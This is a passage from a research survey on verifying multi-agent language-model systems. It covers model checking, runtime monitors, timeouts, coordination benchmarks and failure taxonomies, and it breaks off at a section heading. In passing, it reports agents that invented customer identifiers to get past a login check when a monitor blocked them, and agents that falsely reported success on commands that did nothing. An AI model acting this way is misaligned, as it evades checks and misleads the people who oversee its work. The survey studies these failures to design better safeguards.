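In one task, seven agents (four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor) worked on a survey paper. In the first protocol, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a 97-step run in which the reviewer asked one researcher for a revision and the researcher sent the analyst a second request. The analyst had already stopped, so the researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer.

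In the repaired protocol, the analyst accepts requests in any order until every researcher has finished. A second repair removed a similar mistake from the reviewer's steps. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

Another faulty protocol let a developer agent hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent hold the build server while waiting for the repository. Ordinary tests could easily miss this flaw. None of the nine runs with the faulty protocol ended in a deadlock, and the agents met every objective in the three runs without injected faults. On average, they met 79% of their objectives with one injected fault and 71% with two. With the repaired protocol, they met every objective in all nine runs.

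### What TLC checked

TLC checked the following properties:

- Two agents never hold the same lock at once.
- The system never reaches a state where work remains but no agent can take a step (a deadlock).
- No agent finishes while still holding a lock.
- When all the agents have finished, no unread messages remain.
- No channel ever holds more than a set number of messages, normally three.

All of these are safety properties. The PlusCal text declares every agent a "fair process", which adds weak fairness to the TLA+ specification, but this doesn't affect the results because feasible fairness assumptions don't change which safety properties hold, as explained in the first section.

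Xia and colleagues chose not to check liveness because many correct protocols contain loops that may never end. For example, a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a paper forever. This is a good reason not to require every run to finish, but TLC can also check conditional liveness properties, such as "if the reviewer is strongly fair towards accepting, the paper is eventually published". If this property failed, the cause would be a flaw in the protocol rather than a strict reviewer.

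Without a liveness check, some bad protocols pass verification. Suppose two agents keep handing the same task to each other. One of them can always take the next step, so TLC reports no deadlock. TLC also reports no deadlock if two agents wait for each other while a third keeps working forever. The checks for leftover locks and messages apply only when agents finish, so they pass automatically if the agents never finish.

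The limit on messages per channel also matters. Xia and colleagues rechecked five of the hardest protocols with limits of three, five and seven messages. Four passed each time, and the fifth timed out after 300 seconds at every limit. They report having to lower the limit or simplify how agents retry to fit some protocols within TLC's budget, so those proofs may leave out behaviour that the original task called for.

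### How the verified protocols performed

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks, three difficulty levels of each of 16 scenarios, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to design the protocols. Every task ended with a protocol that passed TLC:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 14 |
| Medium | 16 | 12 |
| Hard | 16 | 4 |

The other 18 tasks needed between one and four repairs. Of the 29 repairs, 20 fixed deadlocks, five dealt with checks that ran out of time, three with syntax errors and one with unread messages. All nine tasks that used only locks passed without repair, probably because language models have learned the standard solution of taking locks in a fixed order. TLC checked each final protocol in less than a minute.

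They then had agents carry out the tasks in simulations, with four ways of running them:

- **Monitored:** the agents follow the verified steps in their prompts, and the monitor rejects operations outside the permitted list.
- **Prompt only:** the agents have the same tools and instructions but no such monitor.
- **Mediated:** a separate program handles all locks and messages for the agents.
- **Chat only:** the agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without a protocol or locks.

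They ran each of the 48 tasks in all four ways, with two language models and with zero, one or two injected faults, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row.

| Way of running | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
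|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediated | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

(In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.)

TLC had proved every one of these protocols free of deadlock, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs got stuck. According to Xia and colleagues, this happened because agents took steps in the wrong order. The monitor checks whether an agent is allowed to use a channel or a lock, but not whether it does so at the right point in the protocol. The order therefore depends on the language model following its prompt, which is the second link in the earlier table. Xia and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to track each agent's position in the protocol, so that it could check the order too.

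The mediated agents got stuck least often but finished fewer tasks than the monitored ones. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator couldn't adapt, and the agents couldn't work around it.

Comparing the four groups doesn't isolate the value of verification, because the "prompt only" agents also had instructions from the verified protocol. With the weaker model, gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated agents and by 30 to 36 for the other two groups. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with limiting the drop. Enforcement seems a more likely explanation, since the "prompt only" agents had the protocol and their completion still fell about twice as much.

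Xia and colleagues tested verification more directly in a separate experiment. For each of 15 tasks, they ran a protocol that had failed TLC and one that had passed, with the same monitor, for 270 runs in total. Verification reduced the share of stuck runs from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised average completion from 72.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that repairing the protocol helps real agents, although they designed both the system and the tasks, and the agents in this experiment all used one small model, gpt-5-mini.

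### Liveness in the wider literature

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce requirements on language-model agents. It doesn't count how many studies check liveness, but its definitions mostly exclude it. It treats a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a requirement as a safety property of that sequence. It uses a finite version of temporal logic, in which "eventually" means "before the plan ends". A finished plan can violate such a requirement, so no fairness assumption is involved.

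The review also compares seven verification and enforcement systems by the dangers each one addresses, such as forbidden sequences of actions, leaked data and misused tools. None of the categories covers a counterparty that never answers. This suggests that researchers check safety far more often than liveness, but the review can't be used to estimate the ratio, because it set out to find work on safety and missed 11 relevant papers that a repeated search found.

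Strategic questions are also rare. The two multi-agent verification studies in the review each combine all the agents into a single state machine. Neither checks what one group of agents can force against the others, which is the kind of property ATL expresses.

The review's strongest warning is about the last link in the earlier table. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its translations followed the language's grammar in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. This is a single test of older models, so current models may do much better, but a proof about a mistranslated requirement still doesn't show that the system meets the intended one.

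AgentProof, one of the systems in the review, extracts the graph of possible steps directly from an agent program, without requiring a translation of the agent's design. It then checks rules such as "a human must approve before this step". Dantas and colleagues report that, of the 18 programs AgentProof examined, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The tool takes less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 nodes, but it can't check steps that an agent generates while running.

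Liveness does appear in Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*. They model a host agent that splits a user's request into subtasks and delegates them to other agents and tools. They then state 30 properties in temporal logic, which they class as liveness, safety, completeness or fairness. The first is that every user request eventually gets a response:

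AG(request ⇒ AF response)

Here A means "on every run". For this property to hold when the host waits for another company's agent, the designers must either assume that this agent is fair or give the host something to do when no answer comes.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A run-time monitor is a program that observes a system as it works and can block actions. It checks what happens, so it doesn't need a model of the agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes such a monitor for agents that negotiate and presents it as a lighter alternative to model checking. The monitor checks each message against fixed rules but doesn't prove that a property holds in all possible states.

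A monitor can enforce a safety rule on any agent whose actions have to pass through it. For example, a monitor that controls the payment system can enforce the rule "no payment above €1,000 without approval" whether the request comes from the company's own agent, a hostile counterparty or a confused language model. In the TraceFix experiments, the monitor rejected 1,354 invalid operations by the gpt-5-mini agents, about three per run, and no agent violated a lock. The agents that had only a chat room violated locks 879 times.

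Blocking an agent's forbidden actions doesn't ensure that it completes its task. Dantas and colleagues discuss an experiment on simulated customer service in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past a login check. The experiment used two fairly small models, and nobody has repeated it.

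Agent-C, another system in the review, replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one as the language model writes it. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Substitution works here because the system controls the agent's own output, but no monitor can write a genuine answer for another company's agent.

A monitor also can't detect that a counterparty has broken an unbounded fairness assumption because, as Dijkstra objected, the missing event could still come after any finite log. The monitor therefore needs a deadline, and someone has to decide what happens when that deadline passes.

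### A timeout with a fallback

Suppose a buyer's agent asks a supplier's agent for a price. The original requirement is that the supplier eventually answers:

G(request ⇒ F answer)

The buyer's developers can't guarantee this, so they replace it with a requirement that the buyer can meet alone: within 30 seconds of every request, there is a valid answer or a safe exit. They program the buyer as follows:

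1. Send the request and start a 25-second timer.
2. If a valid answer arrives while the request is open, record it and close the request.
3. If the timer runs out first, close the request, ignore any later answer, release all locks and tell the owner that there is no price.

Closing the request is an indivisible step, so the buyer can't both accept an answer and exit. The developers also establish that, on their own machine, the buyer's program checks its messages and timer at least once a second, either way of finishing takes at most three seconds, and the clock drifts by at most one second in this time.

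If no valid answer closes the request, the timer runs out after 25 seconds. The program notices this within one more second and finishes the exit within another three. Allowing one second for the clock, the total is at most

25 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 30 seconds.

The same calculation applies if a valid answer closes the request just before the timeout. An invalid answer counts as no answer. The proof therefore holds for any supplier, including a hostile or crashed one.

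Justness alone would guarantee only an eventual exit. The 30-second limit comes from the three facts about timing, which the developers can measure and control. The new requirement is also a safety property, so a log can show that it was violated. If 31 seconds pass with neither an answer nor an exit, the fault lies in the buyer's program or machine, not with the supplier.

Getting this guarantee means giving up the assurance that the buyer will receive an answer. A buyer that exits after every request satisfies the new requirement but never buys anything. The timeout also excludes honest suppliers that are slow. If 2% of good answers take longer than 25 seconds, the buyer loses those offers. A longer timer would save some of them, but the buyer would wait longer for every silent supplier.

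The supplier can also now force the exit by staying silent. This does little harm if the exit only reports that there is no price. If the buyer instead turns automatically to a more expensive supplier, that supplier has a reason to make the first one stall.

The exit is safe in this example because asking for a price commits nobody. Suppose the buyer had sent a binding order for 500 parts. After 25 seconds of silence, it would not know whether the supplier had accepted. If it then ordered 500 parts elsewhere, it might end up with 1,000. The buyer could put an expiry time in the order, but this works only if the supplier respects it. A careful designer therefore has the agent do its waiting before it commits, wherever possible, and check what happened before it tries again.

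### Calls that return without doing the work

A deadline is also of little use if the agent misunderstands what happened before it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *RECEIPT*, for agents that run commands on a computer. A program called the harness starts each command, decides how long to wait, and passes the results back to the agent. The agent relies on what they call the return assumption, that each call returns within a bounded time and has done what the agent asked.

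The first half is easy to enforce. Five of the eight harnesses they examined have time limits, ranging from 10 to 300 seconds. But the call can return while the command is still running. Claude Code, for example, moves a command to the background after 120 seconds, so the command may still take effect later.

The second half fails when a command prompts for an answer, such as whether to delete a file, and nobody is there to give one. Most harnesses avoid a long wait by closing the command's input to signal that no reply will come. Yang and colleagues tested 156 commands with input closed. Eighteen reported success without completing their task, and another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally require. If the harness keeps the input open, nearly all such commands wait until the time limit.

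Their system, Receipt, keeps the input open and asks the operating system what each program is waiting for. If a program is waiting for a reply, Receipt tells the agent so and passes on the question. They tested it on 15 tasks in which an unanswered question blocks the requested action, with five language models and three runs of each combination, or 225 runs per row:

| What the harness does | Tasks completed | False claims of success |
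|---|---|---|
| Closes the input | 153 | 34 |
| Keeps the input open until a time limit | 158 | 28 |
| Uses Receipt | 176 | 9 |

The five models date from 2024, so newer ones may well make fewer false claims. But when a command does nothing and is still reported as successful, even a very capable model can't tell unless it checks the effect itself.

When a harness keeps one terminal open across commands, an agent may already have typed its next command when a program unexpectedly prompts for input. The program then reads that command as the answer. In one test without Receipt, this led a script to rebuild a database. Yang and colleagues designed rules for the order of typing, interrupting and reporting, and checked them with TLC. The design violated five of seven safety properties without the rules and none with them.

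They also checked that the agent can still answer a question, interrupt a program and start a new command. This rules out designs that are safe only because they never deliver anything, which synthesis tools sometimes produce. The check shows that these actions remain possible, which is weaker than showing that they eventually happen. To check the model against the real software, they ran 30 test cases with real processes.

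Receipt recognised 85% of the commands that were waiting for a reply, and never mistook a working command for a waiting one. The remaining 15% look to the harness like commands that are still working, so it still needs a time limit for them.

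## Controlled experiments on whether AI agents behave fairly

A time limit protects an agent from a counterparty that never answers, but developers also want to know how often the agent will need that protection. Researchers have begun to study this by putting language-model agents in small games and markets where one agent can delay or ignore another. These games can't run forever, so the results can't confirm or refute a fairness assumption, but they do show whether agents wait, refuse or give way when the rules allow all three.

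### Five agents and five forks

In Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork and keep it, they are deadlocked and nobody eats. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns this problem into a test for language models. Five copies of the same model play the philosophers for 30 steps. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. An agent that has both forks at the end of a step eats, and both forks return to the table. The standard prompt includes a warning about deadlock and an instruction to maximise the group's meals.

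The agents either all act at the same time or take turns in a fixed order. An episode counts as a deadlock as soon as the agents hold every fork and no agent has two. The rules also count episodes that end before every agent has eaten a target number of meals.

| Agents | Deadlock, acting together | Meals per episode | Deadlock, taking turns | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 13.4 | 0% (0–16) | 3.5 |
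| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 13.7 | 60% (39–78) | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 13.1 | 25% (11–47) | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% (59–88) | 8.1 | 0% (0–11) | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 4.4 | 0% (0–11) | 1.7 |
| Random choice | 13% (5–30) | 9.1 | 0% (0–11) | 1.4 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because each rate comes from only 20 or 30 episodes. The meal counts are the published meals per step multiplied by 30.

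When the agents acted simultaneously, every language model deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. Five copies of a model with the same prompt see the same table, so they tend to reach for the same side at the same moment, which random agents rarely do. A lower deadlock rate didn't always mean more meals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 averaged about the same number of meals despite very different deadlock rates, and all three ate more than the random agents.

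### What prevents the deadlock

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting simultaneously, and changed the conditions around it.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (74–97) | 4.4 |
| Prompt that states the rules but no goal | 100% (84–100) | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% (64–95) | 4.4 |
| One round of messages before each step | 87% (70–95) | 4.2 |
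| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16) | 16.7 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% (1–24) | 16.0 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% (1–24) | 17.6 |
| Prompt to sometimes wait before reaching | 0% (0–16) | 8.3 |
| Prompt with an ordering rule | 0% (0–16) | 22.0 |
| Ten agents and ten forks | 10% (4–26) | 33.3 |

One round of messages made no measurable difference, probably because the agents announce their plans simultaneously and can't adjust to each other's plans. After three rounds, they had usually settled who would go first. An agent's action matched its announced plan only 76% of the time.

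The ordering rule can be proved to prevent deadlock. It numbers the agents from 0 to 4 and tells even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. Agents 0 and 1 then start with the same fork, as do agents 2 and 3, so the five agents have only three different first forks. No agent may take its second fork before its first, so the five can't each hold exactly one fork, which is the only way to reach the deadlock. This safety proof needs no fairness assumption, but it does assume that the agents obey their prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the deadlock in all 20 episodes.

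The proof doesn't guarantee that every agent eats. When two agents reach for the same fork at the same time, the game always gives it to the lower-numbered agent, so agent 1 could lose to agent 0 every time. Among the changes to the five-agent game that eliminated or nearly eliminated deadlock, the ordering rule produced the most meals but also the most uneven distribution of meals.

Deadlock occurs only when every agent holds exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents than with five. Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate fell from 77% to 17%. Random agents also did better in the larger group and never deadlocked. Most of the other changes have results only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room to improve, and it is unclear how much those changes would help the other models.

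### A fair schedule and an agent that waits

When agents take turns, each one sees the previous agent's action before choosing its own. This schedule is fair because every agent gets a turn in every round, yet Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of these episodes.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari looked at the action logs to find out why. In its failed episodes, Claude chose to wait about 36% of the time. Most of its other actions were attempts to take a fork that a neighbour already held. No agent held two forks, and none released the one it had. Gemini 2.5 Flash waited only 11% of the time, but that figure comes from its successful episodes, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models.

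A scheduler can therefore satisfy every fairness assumption about turns while the players get nowhere, as the sender in the alternating bit protocol could.

The exact rate of 60% deserves some caution. Five random agents taking turns averaged only 1.4 meals per episode between them, so most of their episodes must have ended with somebody unfed. The stated timeout rule should count these episodes as deadlocks, but the reported rate is 0%. For Claude, a deadlock seems to have meant that nobody made progress. Claude's groups also averaged slightly more meals than Gemini's, which had no recorded deadlocks. The logs are better evidence than the rate because they show directly that agents with regular turns used them to wait.

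Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a higher sampling temperature, or a prompt that discourages waiting, would probably help, but they tested neither. They don't regard the result as evidence that Claude reasons less well than the others.

### Would a fairness assumption exclude the deadlock?

The agents here can release their forks at any time, so a deadlock need not be permanent. In the usual textbook version it is, because a philosopher never puts down a fork before eating. If all five agents hold their left forks and one releases its fork, a neighbour can take it and eat. A meal is reachable from every position of the forks, including this one.

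Strong fairness of transitions therefore guarantees that somebody eventually eats, by the reachability argument in the second section. A verifier who assumed this kind of fairness would classify every deadlock in the table as a delay. Strong fairness towards releasing doesn't guarantee that anybody eats. All five agents could take their left forks, release them together and repeat this forever. Each agent would then release a fork infinitely often without anybody eating.

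A 30-step episode without a meal disproves the bound "somebody eats in every period of 30 steps", but not the stronger assumption, because somebody might release a fork at step 31. A developer whose agents share a database or a build server would usually care more about such a bound. The meal counts suggest that only one agent acted per step. If so, each agent had only six turns in the episode, which makes the bound tighter than it looks.

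### A reward for doing nothing

A second study by the same researchers, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026), tested newer models. Each agent got one turn per round, in a random order that changed every round. Eating was now a separate action, so a meal took three turns (two to pick up the forks and one to eat), and no agent could eat twice in a five-round episode. The program stopped an episode as a deadlock when every agent held one fork and was waiting for the other.

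| Agents | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.454 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B after training on the reward | 90% | 0.2 | 0.092 |

Each of these rates comes from 30 episodes. They are not comparable with the earlier rates because the prompts, episode length and definition of deadlock all changed, so GPT-5.4's 53% doesn't show that it coordinates worse than GPT-5.2 did.

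Mistral-Small never ate but got almost as high a reward as Grok 4.2. The formula explains this:

reward = 1.0 × (1 if no deadlock, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × meals / (agents × rounds) − 0.3 × variance of the agents' meals − 0.1 × share of "think" actions

The "think" action does nothing, and avoiding deadlock earns a full point whether or not anybody eats. If one of the five agents eats once, the meal adds 0.5 × 1/25 = 0.02 to the reward. But it also makes the agents' meals unequal, with a variance of 0.16, which subtracts 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048, so the first meal lowers the reward. Eating raises the reward only when at least four of the five agents eat. For each of the four closed models in the table, the average penalty for unequal meals was larger than the average bonus for eating.

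In a separate experiment, a small DeepSeek model produced no tool calls that the software could read, so its agents did nothing. Their average reward was still 1.0 in every version of that experiment. The synthesized robot that parks in its counterparty's way succeeds in the same sense.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B on this reward, and the trained model ate slightly less and deadlocked slightly more often than before. The differences are small and come from one training run, so they don't show that the reward caused them. The agents in the table were not given the reward formula, and their prompt told them to eat as many meals as possible. The clearer lesson for evaluators is that a score based mainly on avoiding deadlock can't distinguish an agent that waits for others from one that fails to act.

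### Negotiations with a deadline

Agents in a negotiation have different goals, unlike the dining philosophers, who all want the same thing, and one agent may gain by holding out. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, whose run-time monitor was discussed in the last section, also reports experiments with message formats designed for Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for agents that may belong to different owners.

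In the first task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Their combined score is highest, at 400 points, when each takes all of its preferred good. Splitting both goods equally gives a combined 300. The agents had a limited number of turns to agree, and each combination of model and format ran 30 times.

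In free conversation, the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached agreement in 27 of 30 trials, and the larger, Llama 4 Scout, in 28. With structured messages, both reached agreement every time. When the experimenters read the smaller model's three failures, they found that two were real agreements that their software had missed because the agent hadn't written "ACCEPT" in the expected form. Using an earlier version of the software, they had measured a success rate of only 70%. When a log appears to show a counterparty refusing, the parser may therefore just have failed to recognise its acceptance.

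These high rates are little evidence of how agents would fare with stubborn counterparties, because both agents gained from any reasonable deal and, in the free conversations, were prompted to find a division that both found acceptable. In a harder third task, three agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs within six rounds, and they managed it in 1 of 24 trials. The experimenters attribute the low rate partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to a mistake in their setup, so it isn't good evidence that the agents were unwilling to agree.

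The auction experiment bears on rational verification, which assumes that agents pursue their goals sensibly. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no agent can do better than to bid its true value. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 trials, while the smaller model's was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. The agent that valued the item most won every time with either model, so looking only at who won would not have shown that only Llama 4 Scout followed the theory.

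Two Llama models from one provider are a narrow sample, and neither was among the strongest available in 2026.

### The first offer usually wins

An agent can also ignore a counterparty without refusing it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents act for customers and buy meals or building work from agents that represent businesses. The assistants search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay for one.

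Assistants chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least. When it hired contractors, it chose the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. In many other conditions, assistants chose the second and third offers between 0% and 7% of the time.

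Suppose an assistant shops every day and always takes the first offer, while one seller's offer always arrives second. The assistant could repeatedly accept this seller's offer but never does. Strong fairness towards "accept this seller's offer" would exclude such an assistant, but weak fairness permits it because the option disappears whenever the assistant pays somebody else. The buyer gets what it wants every day, so a liveness proof would hold for the buyer but fail for the seller. Bart is in the same position at the bar if the barman always serves the fastest customer.

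Some sellers never got to make an offer because most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses their search returned, even when it returned a hundred. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all.

Preferring early offers can be rational, since there is no reason to wait for a second offer that is only equally good. However, most models got worse deals when the search returned more businesses. Increasing the results from three to a hundred reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants with more choice receive more poor offers early and accept them.

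The data are too few to show that any offer has no chance of being chosen. The published percentages look like fractions of about 15 choices, and an offer that loses all 15 could still have a true chance of up to 18%. The assistants and businesses also didn't learn from earlier trades, whereas a real seller that kept losing could respond faster or lower its price.

### Does every option have a chance?

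A proof that treats a counterparty as a random chooser needs each relevant action to keep a positive probability. At first sight language models seem to guarantee this. The model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software samples a token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. If T is positive, so is every pᵢ. But common settings break the guarantee:

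- At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a model must write "accept" or "refuse" as its next token, and at temperature T = 1 it gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. At T = 0.6, the probability of "accept" falls to about 0.025. If the software then applies top-p sampling with p = 0.95, it never chooses "accept", because the probability of "refuse" alone exceeds 0.95. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) lists T = 0.6 and p = 0.95 as the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models. An agent that reasons before it answers might still accept, because different reasoning can change the final probabilities. The settings alone are therefore not enough to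 calculate the chance of an action.

Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time, B 30%, A 0.2% and D 0.1% (about one call). An attacker who always targeted D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choice were even. Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected one server just as rarely, while Gemini 3 Flash inspected the server it chose least in about 3% of calls.

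Simpler requests produce similar results. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in about half the calls. It chose 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin. Models from five other families each had a favourite number too.

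A biased chooser is still fair if the chance of each option stays above some positive constant c. The patrol experiment shows how small c might be. If an option is chosen in one call in a thousand, the mean wait for it is a thousand calls.

Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 10 on Qwen3 models and never got an even distribution. Very high temperatures mostly produced answers that the software couldn't read. Some of the bias seems to come from the later stages of training. The base version of one OLMo 3 model gave each digit from 0 to 9 a probability between 6% and 14%, while the version trained to reason gave 69% to the digit 3 and 0.02% to the digit 1.

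Not every model fails on every task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 chose almost evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when prompted in English but always gave the same number when prompted in Chinese. In another comparison, most models chose almost evenly, including Qwen 3.6 in both languages. A developer who measures another agent's choices in one language therefore can't assume the same probabilities in another language.

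### Choices that depend on earlier choices

The patrol agent could not see what it had done in earlier calls, but many real agents keep a record of the conversation. For this reason, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models and 15 probability distributions, distinguishes between samples drawn in separate calls and many samples drawn in one answer.

Gu and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro saw all its previous picks, it chose digits fairly evenly and tended to avoid the ones it had just used. When it wrote a long list of digits in one answer, it sometimes repeated the same sequence every ten digits. Such a list is useless as a source of random numbers, but if the sequence contains every digit, it satisfies strong fairness. It also has a known bound on the wait for each digit, which a good random source would not have.

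This is weak evidence that counterparties with memory will behave fairly, because the model was told to choose evenly among options that had no consequences for it. A supplier's agent has no instruction to accept and refuse equally often. Its record of earlier refusals could just as easily make it more likely to keep refusing, and the chance of acceptance would then shrink over time, as in the earlier waiting examples.

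Developers can give their own agents better randomness by putting a random number in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues did this with a number between 0 and 1, all but the smallest Qwen3 models converted it correctly into an even choice. Asking the model to invent the number doesn't work as well. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "random" strings from every model tested favoured certain characters.

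Letting the model run a random number generator can also fail. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the Gemini models wrote suitable code, but the program that ran it seems to have started from the same internal state each time, so separate calls returned the same value. Gemini 3 Pro avoided this when the prompt told it to start the generator from the current time. Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow that instruction, and calls made at nearly the same moment could still produce biased results. Five philosophers using this method might all get the same number and reach for the same side again.

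## Failure records from running multi-agent AI systems

The games in the last section had only a few moves, and every player knew the rules. Agents that do longer tasks leave richer records, including full logs of what they wrote and did, and reports on incidents serious enough to investigate. Nobody collected these records to test fairness, so developers can't use them to estimate how often counterparties stall. They are more useful for finding which parts of a formal model tend to be wrong.

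### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected logs, which they call traces, from seven open-source systems in which language-model agents work on a task together. They report success rates for six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models:

| System | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Olympiad problems | 59% |
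| MetaGPT | Writing programs | 40% |
| Magentic-One | Questions that require web pages and files | 38% |
| ChatDev | Writing programs | 33% |
| HyperAgent | Fixing bugs in existing software | 25% |
| AppWorld | Errands across apps such as email and music | 13% |

The seventh system, OpenManus, is a general-purpose assistant. In all seven, the agents work for the same user towards the same goal.

To classify the failures, annotators read more than 150 traces without a prepared list of categories and noted whatever went wrong. They then merged their notes into 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators tested the definitions by labelling the same traces separately. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the first five traces it was only 0.24. After they had rewritten the definitions, it reached 0.88. (If chance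 alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agree on 94% of their judgements.)

That figure comes from only 15 traces and from people who had refined the definitions together, so newcomers might agree less. A language model that applied the same definitions agreed with the experts at 0.77. The published collection has since grown to 1,642 traces.

Three of the 14 kinds of failure are close to formal categories. The table's last column is an interpretation, since Cemri and colleagues did not classify failures this way.

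| Failure | Share in the first 200 or so traces | Share in 1,642 traces | Nearest formal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat steps they have already done | 17.1% | 15.7% | Livelock |
| Agents don't recognise when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% | Failed liveness |
| An agent withholds information that another needs | 1.7% | 0.85% | Wrong model of communication |

The shares for all 14 kinds of failure add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the failure labels, not of the runs. One run can have several labels, so the table doesn't show that agents repeated steps in 15.7% of runs.

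Repetition is only a possible sign of livelock, because agents whose trace ends after five repeats might have been about to move on. Many runs also succeed despite repetition. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that diagnose computer outages. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of its successful runs and more than half of its failed ones.

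Not knowing when to stop is a clearer liveness failure, because it can violate the requirement "the team eventually finishes". The agents could stop at every step but don't, so a proof that assumed weak fairness towards "stop" would rest on a false assumption about the developer's own agents, not about an outside counterparty. In a later post with IBM researchers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) class this failure as fatal and advise developers to move the exit conditions from the language model into ordinary code. The exit then depends only on the developer's own program, as the buyer's timeout does, so justness is enough to guarantee it.

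Some proofs about coalitions assume, as Busard and colleagues do, that the members share everything they see. Such a proof doesn't cover a team in which one agent learns that a password has changed and doesn't tell the others. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, which classifies failed handoffs between agents into four types: missing data, references whose meaning shifts, corrupted signals and missing capabilities. A model in which every message arrives complete and means the same to both sides excludes at least the first three.

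### Agents that work for different owners

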